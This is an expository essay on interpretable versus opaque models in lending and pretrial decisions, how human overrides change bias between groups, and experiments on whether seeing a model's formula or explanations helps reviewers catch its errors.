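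Recent tests on tabular data mostly support her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on identifying which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had a heart attack above a randomly chosen person who did not. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and logistic regression scored 0.8405. The best opaque model, a large pre-trained network called TabICL, scored 0.8440, so it ranked one more pair in every thousand correctly than the explainable boosting machine.

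In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.9188 over 40 datasets, ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two popular opaque methods that add up many decision trees. Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the other 24, all three averages work out to about 0.908 or 0.909.

There are exceptions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, a difference of 17 pairs in a thousand. *XNNTab* (2025) reports much larger losses on some of its seven datasets, measured by macro F1, which also runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.942, the paper's own interpretable neural network 0.878, decision trees 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476. Rudin could reply that a score of 0.942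 is a sign of a problem with little noise, to which her argument doesn't apply. That reply is less convincing for another dataset, where XGBoost scored only 0.638 and decision trees 0.448, but the interpretable network nearly matched XGBoost there, at 0.634.

A bank can't easily tell in advance which kind of dataset it has. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, and the methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. So the bank would have to try several methods. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A lender that thought 17 pairs in a thousand were worth the loss of clarity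 could say so publicly. Her stricter proposal would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

A reviewer could not always follow the models that do best in these comparisons. In the heart attack study, the explainable boosting machine had 37 inputs, each with its own curve, plus extra terms for pairs of inputs. A data scientist could study these, but a caseworker couldn't redo the calculation on paper. In the comparison over 40 datasets, two more compact models trailed the leaders by 6 to 14 pairs in a thousand. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. The loss is often modest, but it affects the models that a reviewer with a few minutes per case could use.

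Rudin's claim is more contested for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate there, and attributes this to a lack of noise, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. But she thinks people can build interpretable networks for images. One that she helped to develop identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that doctors and lawyers likewise check decisions against past cases.

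In 2018 Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. That was long before today's image and language models, and there is no obvious equivalent for a language model that reads a benefit claimant's letters. The bird network is also only partly open to inspection, because it learns its own measure of likeness, which may differ from a person's judgement of whether two heads look alike.

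Many public decisions use free text to predict a noisy outcome, as when a social worker's notes are used to judge whether a child will come to harm. That outcome is as uncertain as those predicted from tabular data, so there may be many equally good models, but a simple one can use the notes only if somebody first turns them into meaningful columns. Rudin did something similar in New York when she predicted fires and explosions in manholes from dispatchers' typed reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. She made larger gains by showing the power company's engineers a model they could read, because their comments revealed problems in the data.

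### The case for tested behaviour

In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He starts by asking what someone trusts a model to do. A bank, for example, might want a model to rank its own applicants by risk equally well for men and women. In Shen's view, the model deserves trust to the extent that it is likely to meet those requirements, given the evidence about how it behaves. This evidence can include results on new cases, tests under unusual conditions and mathematical proofs.

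On this account, interpretability is unnecessary because anyone who can run the model as often as they like can collect the evidence without it. It is also insufficient because a formula doesn't show how well it predicts. A reviewer might know every line of the loan score and still not know whether people who score 90 usually default. She can learn that only from the records of past borrowers. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device.

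Two philosophers had already made related arguments. In 2019 Alex John London observed that medicine often depends on treatments that doctors can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that carefully testing a medical AI system for a specific task matters more than explaining how it works. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no settled meaning, and that people mostly want it as a means to other goals, which they can often pursue directly. For example, someone who wants to know whether a lender discriminates can compare its decisions across groups without knowing how its model works.

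The comparison with medicine sets a high standard for testing, because regulators usually expect randomised trials before they approve a drug. Rudin and colleagues cite a critique of fertility clinics that use opaque models, untested in such trials, to help decide which embryos to implant. Lenders would struggle to meet this standard because they have no repayment records for the applicants they refused.

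Good test results can also be misleading. Papers often report an AUC of about 0.89 for models that use the US health survey, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues obtained the same figure with all ten of their models. But the inputs included an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may be consequences of a heart attack. When the researchers removed these two inputs, every model's AUC fell to about 0.84. This drop is about 50 times the difference in AUC between the explainable boosting machine and TabICL.

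More testing on the same survey, with the same inputs, would not have exposed this problem, but a person could have spotted it by reading the list of inputs, without following any calculation. The problem affected the interpretable models as badly as the opaque ones. This suggests that people who rely on tested behaviour need at least to know what goes into the model, and people who rely on an interpretable model still need to ask what its test results mean.

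### How a reviewer can work without following the calculation

Suppose the bank's opaque model uses thousands of transactions from an applicant's account and recommends a refusal. The reviewer can start with information the model lacks. For example, the transactions won't show that the applicant signed a contract for a better-paid job last week. But the reviewer needs to know which data the model uses and how recent they are, or she might count a pay rise a second time.

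She can use records of past errors to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. In an invented example, the bank looks at borrowers it approved even though the model rated them as high risk. It finds that 15% of those with accounts less than a year old missed payments, compared with 50% of the rest. She would then check more carefully any recommendation to refuse someone who opened an account eight months ago. Shen would like developers to publish more evidence of this kind, in a form that non-specialists can understand, and thinks this is more useful than revealing the model's inner workings.

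The reviewer can also change an input and run the model again. Shen notes that a model can repeat its calculation exactly, which a bank can't expect of a human loan officer. If correcting a missing card limit turns the refusal into an approval, the reviewer knows that the mistake affected the decision. If changing only the applicant's postcode has the same effect, she can report this to the people who maintain the model.

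These tests can fail when two wrong inputs are each enough to cause a refusal. Correcting either one alone changes nothing, so the reviewer may conclude that neither matters. With a points score, she would see both at once. She could test pairs of inputs, but a model with 130 inputs has 8,385 pairs, and a model with thousands has millions. A computer could run all these tests quickly, but somebody would still have to decide which results were worth reading.

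The reviewer also needs to be able to run the model. Rudin observes that outsiders may be unable to do this with a secret model, and a reviewer who sees only a finished score has the same problem. Shen considers running a model at will necessary for trust, so his view would also require some vendors to change what they offer.

Shen grants that looking at the formula may answer a question that would otherwise take many test runs, and that interpretability helps when people can't specify in advance everything they want from a model. He weighs these advantages against the risk that a transparent model predicts less well. Explanations also create a second problem of trust, because users may not know whether the explanation itself is reliable.

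### Where the two views disagree

Neither side wants reviewers simply to trust models more. Rudin and colleagues write that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that people may decide not to. Shen wants people's trust to match the model's reliability rather than be as high as possible. The two sides disagree largely about what happens when people use these models, which researchers can test.

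Rudin expects reviewers to detect errors better with an interpretable model. Her evidence from New York involves engineers who knew the power grid well and could discuss the model with the people building it. A loan reviewer with a few minutes per file is in a different position. Seeing the model's formula might help her find a mistake, or the formula might look so sensible that she stops checking. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested which of these happens by asking people to review a model's estimates of apartment prices.

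The two sides also differ on whether people can trust explanations of opaque models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns the explanations of an opaque model into a predictor and measures how much accuracy this loses. The losses were small on the tabular datasets it studied, and the paper concludes that, for such data, an opaque model with explanations keeps its accuracy and gives up little of what an interpretable model would have shown. By contrast, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, cite research in which explanations worked less well for some groups than for others, and in which developers could train a model to hide its discrimination from the common explanation methods. They also warn that people trust a faulty model too much when its explanations agree with their own opinions. These problems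 could exist even if the average loss is small. For example, an explanation method might be accurate for most applicants and still mislead the reviewer about the few whose refusals she should have questioned.

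## Two views on whether human overrides reduce or add bias

A reviewer who can recognise the model's mistakes still chooses which ones to correct, and for whom. Supporters of human discretion expect these choices to make outcomes fairer, because people can consider circumstances that a score leaves out. Critics expect reviewers to bring back the prejudice that many organisations hoped to avoid by using an algorithm.

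### The case for discretion

The case of the applicant with the unreported card limit is a simple argument for giving reviewers discretion. Her reviewer can see that the score depends on a wrong figure, or may know something that isn't in the data. If missing limits are more common in one group, correcting them will also reduce the disparity between groups.

Reviewers may also care about things that the model doesn't predict. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate a risk score for people awaiting trial and send the court a recommendation to release or detain them. Officers can override this recommendation if they give written reasons. Such scores generally predict whether someone will be arrested again or miss a court date. One officer said she would not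 recommend release for a homeless person who used heroin daily and had no friends or family, because she thought that person would end up back in jail or dead. The score could be accurate and still not account for the risk of death.

Another officer described a person charged with arson who had no criminal record. The tool recommended release. The officer would also require a release plan agreed with local community services, because so little was known about the person. Riley accepts that officers' judgment can help in unusual cases like this, where the model's training data contain few similar people.

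Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, by which Binns means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A credit model can't do this because it relies only on how earlier borrowers with similar figures behaved.

Even if loan officers also generalise from the borrowers they remember, they can ask an applicant why she missed a payment and consider her answer, including one unlike any they have heard before. The argument doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate than the model or reducing disparities. Binns treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate parts of justice, and asks how an organisation can accommodate all the parts when people review an algorithm's output.

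### The case against discretion

A scoring formula gives two applicants with the same figures the same score, but a reviewer may treat them differently. Selective adherence, which means following the algorithm's advice mainly when it fits one's prejudices, makes this easy to hide. When a reviewer refuses people from a group he distrusts, each refusal agrees with the algorithm, so none looks suspicious by itself.

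Reviewers can also be inconsistent without being prejudiced. Virginia's risk score counts whether a defendant has a job. One pretrial officer told Riley that this meant working at least 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency said 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. A defendant who works 25 hours therefore gets a different score depending on who interviews him. Another officer admitted to changing the employment and drug history entries for defendants near a cutoff to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes gave the defendant the better result.

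Virginia's guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can avoid this limit by writing comments for the court instead of recording an override. The official override rate therefore leaves out some of the discretion officers use, just as the override rate at the bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied left out managers' changes to balance-sheet figures.

Some of the officers' reasons had little to do with the defendant. One would not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences, many of whom had no criminal record, because of how it would look. Another recommended against release in rape cases because "I don't want it to come back on me", and preferred to leave responsibility for releasing the person to the judge. Overrides like these make decisions harsher without adding any information about the defendant.

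Even well-meant overrides can go in opposite directions. Riley points out that one officer might recommend detention for someone with a drug problem while another recommends release with counselling. Whether the defendant is released then depends partly on which officer is working that day.

These interviews explain why officers override, but they can't show how often officers do so or how the overrides affect different racial groups. In the quantitative studies that Riley reviews, judges' overrides have more often favoured White defendants and gone against Black and Latino ones, whereas overrides by child welfare workers, as in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may have reduced racial disparities.

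### How overrides change the gap between groups

Both patterns are possible with the same algorithm. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusal, or "flags" the applicant, for a share a of a group. Reviewers cancel a share c of the flags, and they refuse a share d of the people the algorithm did not flag. The group's final refusal rate is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)d

The first term is the flags that reviewers uphold, and the second is the refusals they add. In the invented figures below, the algorithm flags 60% of group B and 40% of group A. Wherever there is review, reviewers also refuse 10% of the unflagged people in each group.

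| Flags that reviewers cancel | Final rate, group B | Final rate, group A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 25% in B, 10% in A | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
| 10% in B, 25% in A | 58% | 36% | 22 points |
| 25% in both | 49% | 36% | 13 points |

In the second row, reviewers reverse the rejections of 15 people in group B and 4 in group A out of every 100 applicants, which is the result supporters of discretion hope for. In the third row, they reverse the rejections of 6 people in group B and 10 in group A, as a reviewer prejudiced against group B might.

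Selective adherence can create a gap between groups even if the algorithm's recommendations had none. If the algorithm flags 50% of each group and reviewers cancel 10% of the flags in group B and 25% in group A, the final rates are 45% for group B and 37.5% for group A.

The reviewers in the last row of the table need not have any judgment at all. They could cancel one flag in four by rolling dice, without reading the files or knowing anyone's group, and the gap would still fall from 20 points to 13. This happens because group B has more flags to cancel and fewer unflagged people to refuse. When c and d are the same in both groups, subtracting one final rate from the other gives

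new gap = old gap × (1 − c − d)

With c at 25% and d at 10%, the factor is 0.65. If reviewers tossed a coin for every applicant, c and d would both be 50% and the gap would disappear, because the recommendation would have no effect.

Reviewers can even favour group A and still reduce the gap. If they cancel 20% of flags in group B and 25% in group A, the final flag rates are 52% in group B and 36% in group A, a gap of 16 points. So a smaller gap after review does not show that the reviewers were fair or that they cancelled the right flags.

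Judging whether reviewers chose well requires checking the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose each group has 100 people, 70% of the flagged people would default, and 80% of the others would repay. The algorithm is then right about 150 of the 200 people. Reviewers who override at random cancel 25 flags and add 10 refusals, and on average their final decisions are right for only 134 people. Well-informed reviewers who cancel and add just as many refusals in each group, but change only mistaken recommendations, are right about 185. Both sets of reviewers end with refusal rates of 49% in one group and 36% in the other, so comparing those rates would not distinguish them.

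In this example, 50 people in group B would default and 40 in group A, so perfect decisions would leave a gap of 10 points. Reviewers who reduced the gap to 7 points would have made some mistakes in doing so.

The difference between cancelling 25% and 10% of flags may come from how many flags reviewers examine in each group. Suppose reviewers cancel half of the flags they examine, whatever the applicant's group. If they examine 50% of the flags in one group and 20% in the other, they cancel 25% and 10%. This could happen if the bank reviews a refusal only when the applicant appeals, and people in one group are more likely to know that they can. Training reviewers to be less prejudiced would not correct the difference. Binns warns that applying human judgment unevenly can give some people more individual justice than others.

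### What to compare the decisions with

Researchers can compare three arrangements: the algorithm alone, people alone, and people who see the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose the gap in refusal rates between two groups of applicants is 25 points when loan officers work alone, 10 points if the bank follows every recommendation, and 16 points when officers review the recommendations. The bank can truthfully say that introducing the algorithm reduced the gap by 9 points compared with officers working alone, and a critic can truthfully say that human review increased it by 6 points compared with following every recommendation.

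A bank deciding whether to buy the software needs to compare officers using the algorithm with officers working alone. A bank that already has the software and is deciding whether to keep human review should compare the reviewed decisions with the algorithm's recommendations. Comparing the algorithm alone with people alone is common, but it helps little with either choice if nobody plans to let the algorithm decide by itself. Riley notes that risk scores could plausibly reduce both jail populations and racial inequity if they replaced judges' decisions entirely, but judges still make the final decisions.

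The data for these comparisons differ in quality. Many organisations record both the recommendation and the final decision, so the effect of overrides on refusal rates is easy to calculate. But if staff adjust the inputs until they get the recommendation they want, the recorded recommendation already partly reflects their judgement. The only records of decisions made by people alone may date from before the organisation bought the software, when the applicants or the economy may have been different. Hiding the recommendation from reviewers in randomly chosen cases gives a cleaner comparison. Whichever method is used, accuracy is harder to measure because refused applicants have no repayment records.

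Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. Anyone assessing its harms should therefore examine the organisation that uses it. The loan example supports this, since an audit of the software would have shown a gap of 10 points while applicants faced a gap of 16. Researchers still need the audit figure to work out how much the reviewers contributed. Narayanan also considers discrimination too narrow a way to understand the harms of algorithmic decisions, and none of these comparisons addresses that criticism.

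### Removing protected attributes when a biased person decides

Lenders often leave attributes such as race or sex out of a model so that it treats otherwise similar people alike. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows mathematically that leaving them out can have the opposite effect when a biased person makes the final decision.

Suppose a loan officer estimates how much of a loan each applicant will repay, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two applicants differ only in that one is from group A and the other is from group B. She believes such applicants repay 81 on average in group A and 71 in group B. The true averages are 81 and 79, so she is right that group B repays less but greatly exaggerates the difference.

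A group-blind algorithm, trained on equal numbers from both groups, predicts that applicants like these repay 80 on average. She had expected 76, so she raises her estimates. Because the prediction contains no information about the difference between the groups, she raises both estimates by the same amount. If she gives the algorithm's data three times as much weight as her own belief, her estimates become 84 and 74, which are still 10 points apart.

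A group-specific algorithm would give her 81 for group A and 79 for group B. With the same weights, her estimates become 81 and 77, and the disparity falls to 4 points. In general it is

(1 − w) × (difference she believes in) + w × (true difference)

where w is the weight she gives to the data. This weight increases with the number of past cases and with her uncertainty about her own belief. It decreases when individual outcomes vary more around the average.

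| Disparity in the estimates | Group-blind algorithm | Group-specific algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Loan officer with the algorithm | 10 points | 4 points |

So removing group membership reduces the disparity if the bank follows the algorithm automatically, but increases it if this officer decides. When the algorithm acts alone, fairness and accuracy conflict as usual, because using group membership makes it more accurate but increases the disparity. But when the officer decides and there is enough data, using group membership makes her estimates both more accurate and less unequal, because it corrects her mistaken belief.

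The result applies to an officer who wants to be accurate and will change her mind when she sees data. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if her belief is too rigid for data to change or if she dislikes a group. They don't treat it as a general reason to use protected attributes, because doing so may be illegal or objectionable for other reasons. A bank might get some of the benefit by telling its officers how small the true difference between groups is, without including group membership in anyone's score.

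Gillis and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which people estimated how others had done on a six-question maths test. They recruited 1,241 participants, who made 14,248 estimates and earned more for accurate ones. For each test-taker, participants saw the person's age, gender and education, and the average score of a group of earlier test-takers. This average served as a transparent algorithm. Some participants saw an average for men and women combined, and others an average for the test-taker's own gender. The averages also differed in whether they were limited to people of a similar age, or of a similar age and education.

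Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) registered the hypothesis that gender-specific averages would raise estimates for women relative to men, and their preliminary results support it. With the profiles weighted to match the original test-takers, participants given combined averages rated men higher, although women had done better. For participants given gender-specific averages, the difference between estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

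The explanation was more complicated than the model. Women in the original sample were less likely to have a four-year degree, and participants seem to have misjudged how education related to performance for each gender. Participants rated men and women with the same mix of ages and education about equally when given combined averages, but rated women higher when given gender-specific averages. The gender-specific averages made their estimates more accurate, because women had done better than men of similar age and education, especially older women with degrees. But they also increased the disparity between otherwise similar men and women, which is the measure the model uses.

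Participants knew almost nothing about the individual test-takers that the algorithm could not have used, so the experiment does not test the main argument for discretion. Every participant also saw some kind of average, so the experiment can compare two kinds of algorithmic advice, but not advice with no advice. In a talk on the same project, Gillis (2025) described a model that also covers the decision-maker's preferences, and concluded that leaving out group membership may fail to reduce disparities and may increase them in certain contexts.

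### More accurate predictions and a biased reviewer

*Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows that buying a more accurate model to reduce discrimination can make matters worse for some of a bank's applicants, even if the model is unbiased.

In Khan's model, White and minority applicants have the same distribution of true default risk. The algorithm's prediction is the true risk plus a random error, which averages zero in both groups. A reviewer adds a penalty to each minority applicant's prediction and refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, she approves White applicants with predictions up to 0.5 but minority applicants only up to 0.4.

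With perfect predictions, the reviewer would refuse a minority applicant with a true risk of 0.45 but approve a White applicant with the same risk. With imprecise predictions, an error may lower the minority applicant's predicted risk below 0.4, in which case she approves him despite the penalty. Khan describes such applicants as "saved by randomness", and they become rarer as predictions improve.

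Applying Khan's formula to these numbers gives the approval rates below. The typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.2 for the old model and 0.05 for the new one.

| True risk | Old model: White / minority | Gap | New model: White / minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 84% / 69% | 15 points | 100% / 98% | 2 points |
| 0.45 | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 84% / 16% | 68 points |
| 0.60 | 31% / 16% | 15 points | 2% / 0% | 2 points |

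The new model almost eliminates discrimination against applicants who are clearly safe or clearly risky, because the penalty rarely changes the decision for them. It more than triples discrimination against those in between. The total effect depends on how many applicants are clear cases and how many are in between. In Khan's calculations, discrimination rose most when applicants clustered around a cutoff of 0.5. When Khan lowered the cutoff to 0.25 but kept applicants clustered around 0.5, a more precise model could reduce total discrimination, provided the penalty and the original errors were large.

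Much of Khan's argument depends on the assumption that the penalty stays the same when the model improves. Khan defends this for the short run because the bank may replace its model without telling reviewers how much better the new one is, reviewers get little feedback on their decisions, and they may not know what the model takes into account. An interpretable model might help with the last problem, because a reviewer who penalises minority applicants for supposedly unstable jobs could see that the score already includes time in the current job. It would not help if she penalised them because she disliked them.

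Gillis and colleagues assume the opposite, that the officer revises her belief when she sees the algorithm's number. If the officer in their example always deducted 10 points from group B, as Khan's reviewer would, the disparity would be 10 points with the group-blind algorithm and 12 with the group-specific one, so removing group membership would reduce the disparity after all. A bank choosing between the two algorithms would need to know whether its reviewers' bias is a mistaken belief that data can correct or a fixed penalty.

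Khan also worries that people will blame the wrong part of the system. If discrimination rises after a bank introduces a new model, comparing decisions before and after can't show whether the model is biased or has made the reviewers' existing bias more effective. In the second case, correcting the training data would achieve nothing, and Khan suggests that the bank might reduce the reviewers' discretion instead. But this would also stop them from correcting a missing card limit.

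## Whether seeing how a model works helps reviewers catch its errors

Rudin expects people to catch more of a model's mistakes when they can follow its calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. People who saw a simple formula were much better at predicting the model's output but no better at using the model. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting a large error by the model.

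### The apartment-price experiments

The apartments were on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and showed them eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance to the subway, and distance to a school.

The researchers randomly varied two things. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either the formula or only its output. The two-feature formula was

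price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment of 750 square feet with one bathroom came to $840,000. The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added weights for the other six facts. The two models were about equally accurate, and with one exception their rounded predictions were the same for every apartment in the test. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. A further group had no model.

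In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the sale price of each, and then moved on to twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Ten of the twelve were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model handles such apartments badly because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Apartment 11, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

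Participants had no information about the apartments beyond the facts on the screen. Those with the two-feature model could see six facts that the model did not use, including the number of bedrooms. The eight-feature model used the number of bedrooms, but participants could still apply common sense about how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment needs. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's predictions and with actual sale prices. Apartment 12 had no sale price, so they compared estimates for it only with the model's prediction.

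The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The table shows effect sizes, calculated from the paper's test statistics, in standard deviations, which measure how much participants differed from one another. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large.

| Task | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
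|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's output | Two-feature formula visible, against the other three presentations | 0.88 more accurate | 0.98 more accurate |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two-feature formula visible, against eight-feature formula hidden | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
| Correcting the model on apartment 12 | Formula visible, against formula hidden | 0.19 less correction | 0.34 less correction |

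The first row shows a large benefit, the one an interpretable model should most obviously bring, but it didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors if they had followed the model more closely. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the average errors in the apartment study as $331,000 for people alone, $200,000 for the model alone and $232,000 for people with the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed it no more closely.

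On apartment 12, people with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the model's formula overestimated by somewhat more. The paper's statistics imply a difference of about $37,000 in the first experiment, which is small next to a $1.5 million prediction. The result for apartment 11 was less clear. People who saw a formula did not depart from the model significantly more or less than the others, but their estimates were further from the actual sale price.

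In both experiments, the people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at guessing the model's output, followed the model least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern is worrying because the additive models that do well in accuracy tests may have dozens of inputs.

### Why a visible formula got in the way

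Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that one of two causes is information overload, in which people focused on the coefficients fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

The other is anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's output still on the screen. People who knew the two-feature formula could work out that it would give about $1.5 million, so the number on their screen was far too high. People without the formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. They therefore guessed lower, and this misunderstanding may have helped them by giving them a lower anchor.

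The third experiment changed the order. A thousand new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes their estimate to $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" also made no significant difference.

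This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's errors on the unusual apartments about as well as everyone else. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms on their first look, before the coefficients could distract them. But no experiment randomly assigned people to estimate before or after seeing the model, so the evidence for the improvement comes from comparing separate experiments. The third experiment also had only three practice apartments and did not ask people to guess the model's output.

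The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested the overload explanation more directly. Participants did not guess the model's output, which removed that anchor. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and told them to take it into account.

Without the message, showing the formula again reduced correction of the three-bathroom apartment by 0.37 standard deviations, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference was zero. On a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message reduced the difference from 0.35 to 0.16, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

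These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. The message also told people to consider the odd layout, so it might have helped someone who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the formula anyway. A bank using such messages would need a way to identify unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose a second model for this. That model could flag unusual combinations of recorded facts, but it would probably miss the loan applicant with the unreported card limit, because using 90% of one's credit isn't unusual.

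The experiments have other limits. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee. The researchers tested one linear model and one kind of error. The error always made the price too high, and anyone could have spotted it from the facts on the screen. The opaque model was a short formula that participants couldn't see, so the results are better evidence about concealing a simple model than about using a complex one.

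### When explanations make people agree

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues list eight, and in all of them the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI reached 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will make them more accurate, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

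Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that most supported the answer, chosen by the post-hoc method LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

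On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had most influenced its answer. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

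Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognise these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

Poor explanations don't seem to be the main problem, since the researcher's hand-picked phrases were not significantly better than LIME's. Another version also gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a reason to doubt the AI's answer to a logic question doesn't show which answer is right.

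### The effort of checking an explanation

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation should help when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

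The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. They measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Some participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and others read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right").

The drawn route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, where people could find the exit more easily by themselves. The written directions contained the same information but did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

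People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This is a reason for caution about experiments that pay a flat fee, including the apartment experiments. A loan officer has more at stake in a decision than a participant earning $2.50, although she may also be under pressure to get through a queue of files.

The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the explanation to the end would find the error. Checking the three-line loan score would not reveal the missing card limit. The bank could give the reviewer something like the blue line by adding one line of text to the screen to show that the card company reported no limit and that the score used the highest balance instead. She could act on that without the rest of the formula.

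### Asking for a judgment first

If people accept recommendations without thinking, an organisation can change when the recommendations appear. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces intended to make people think harder. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

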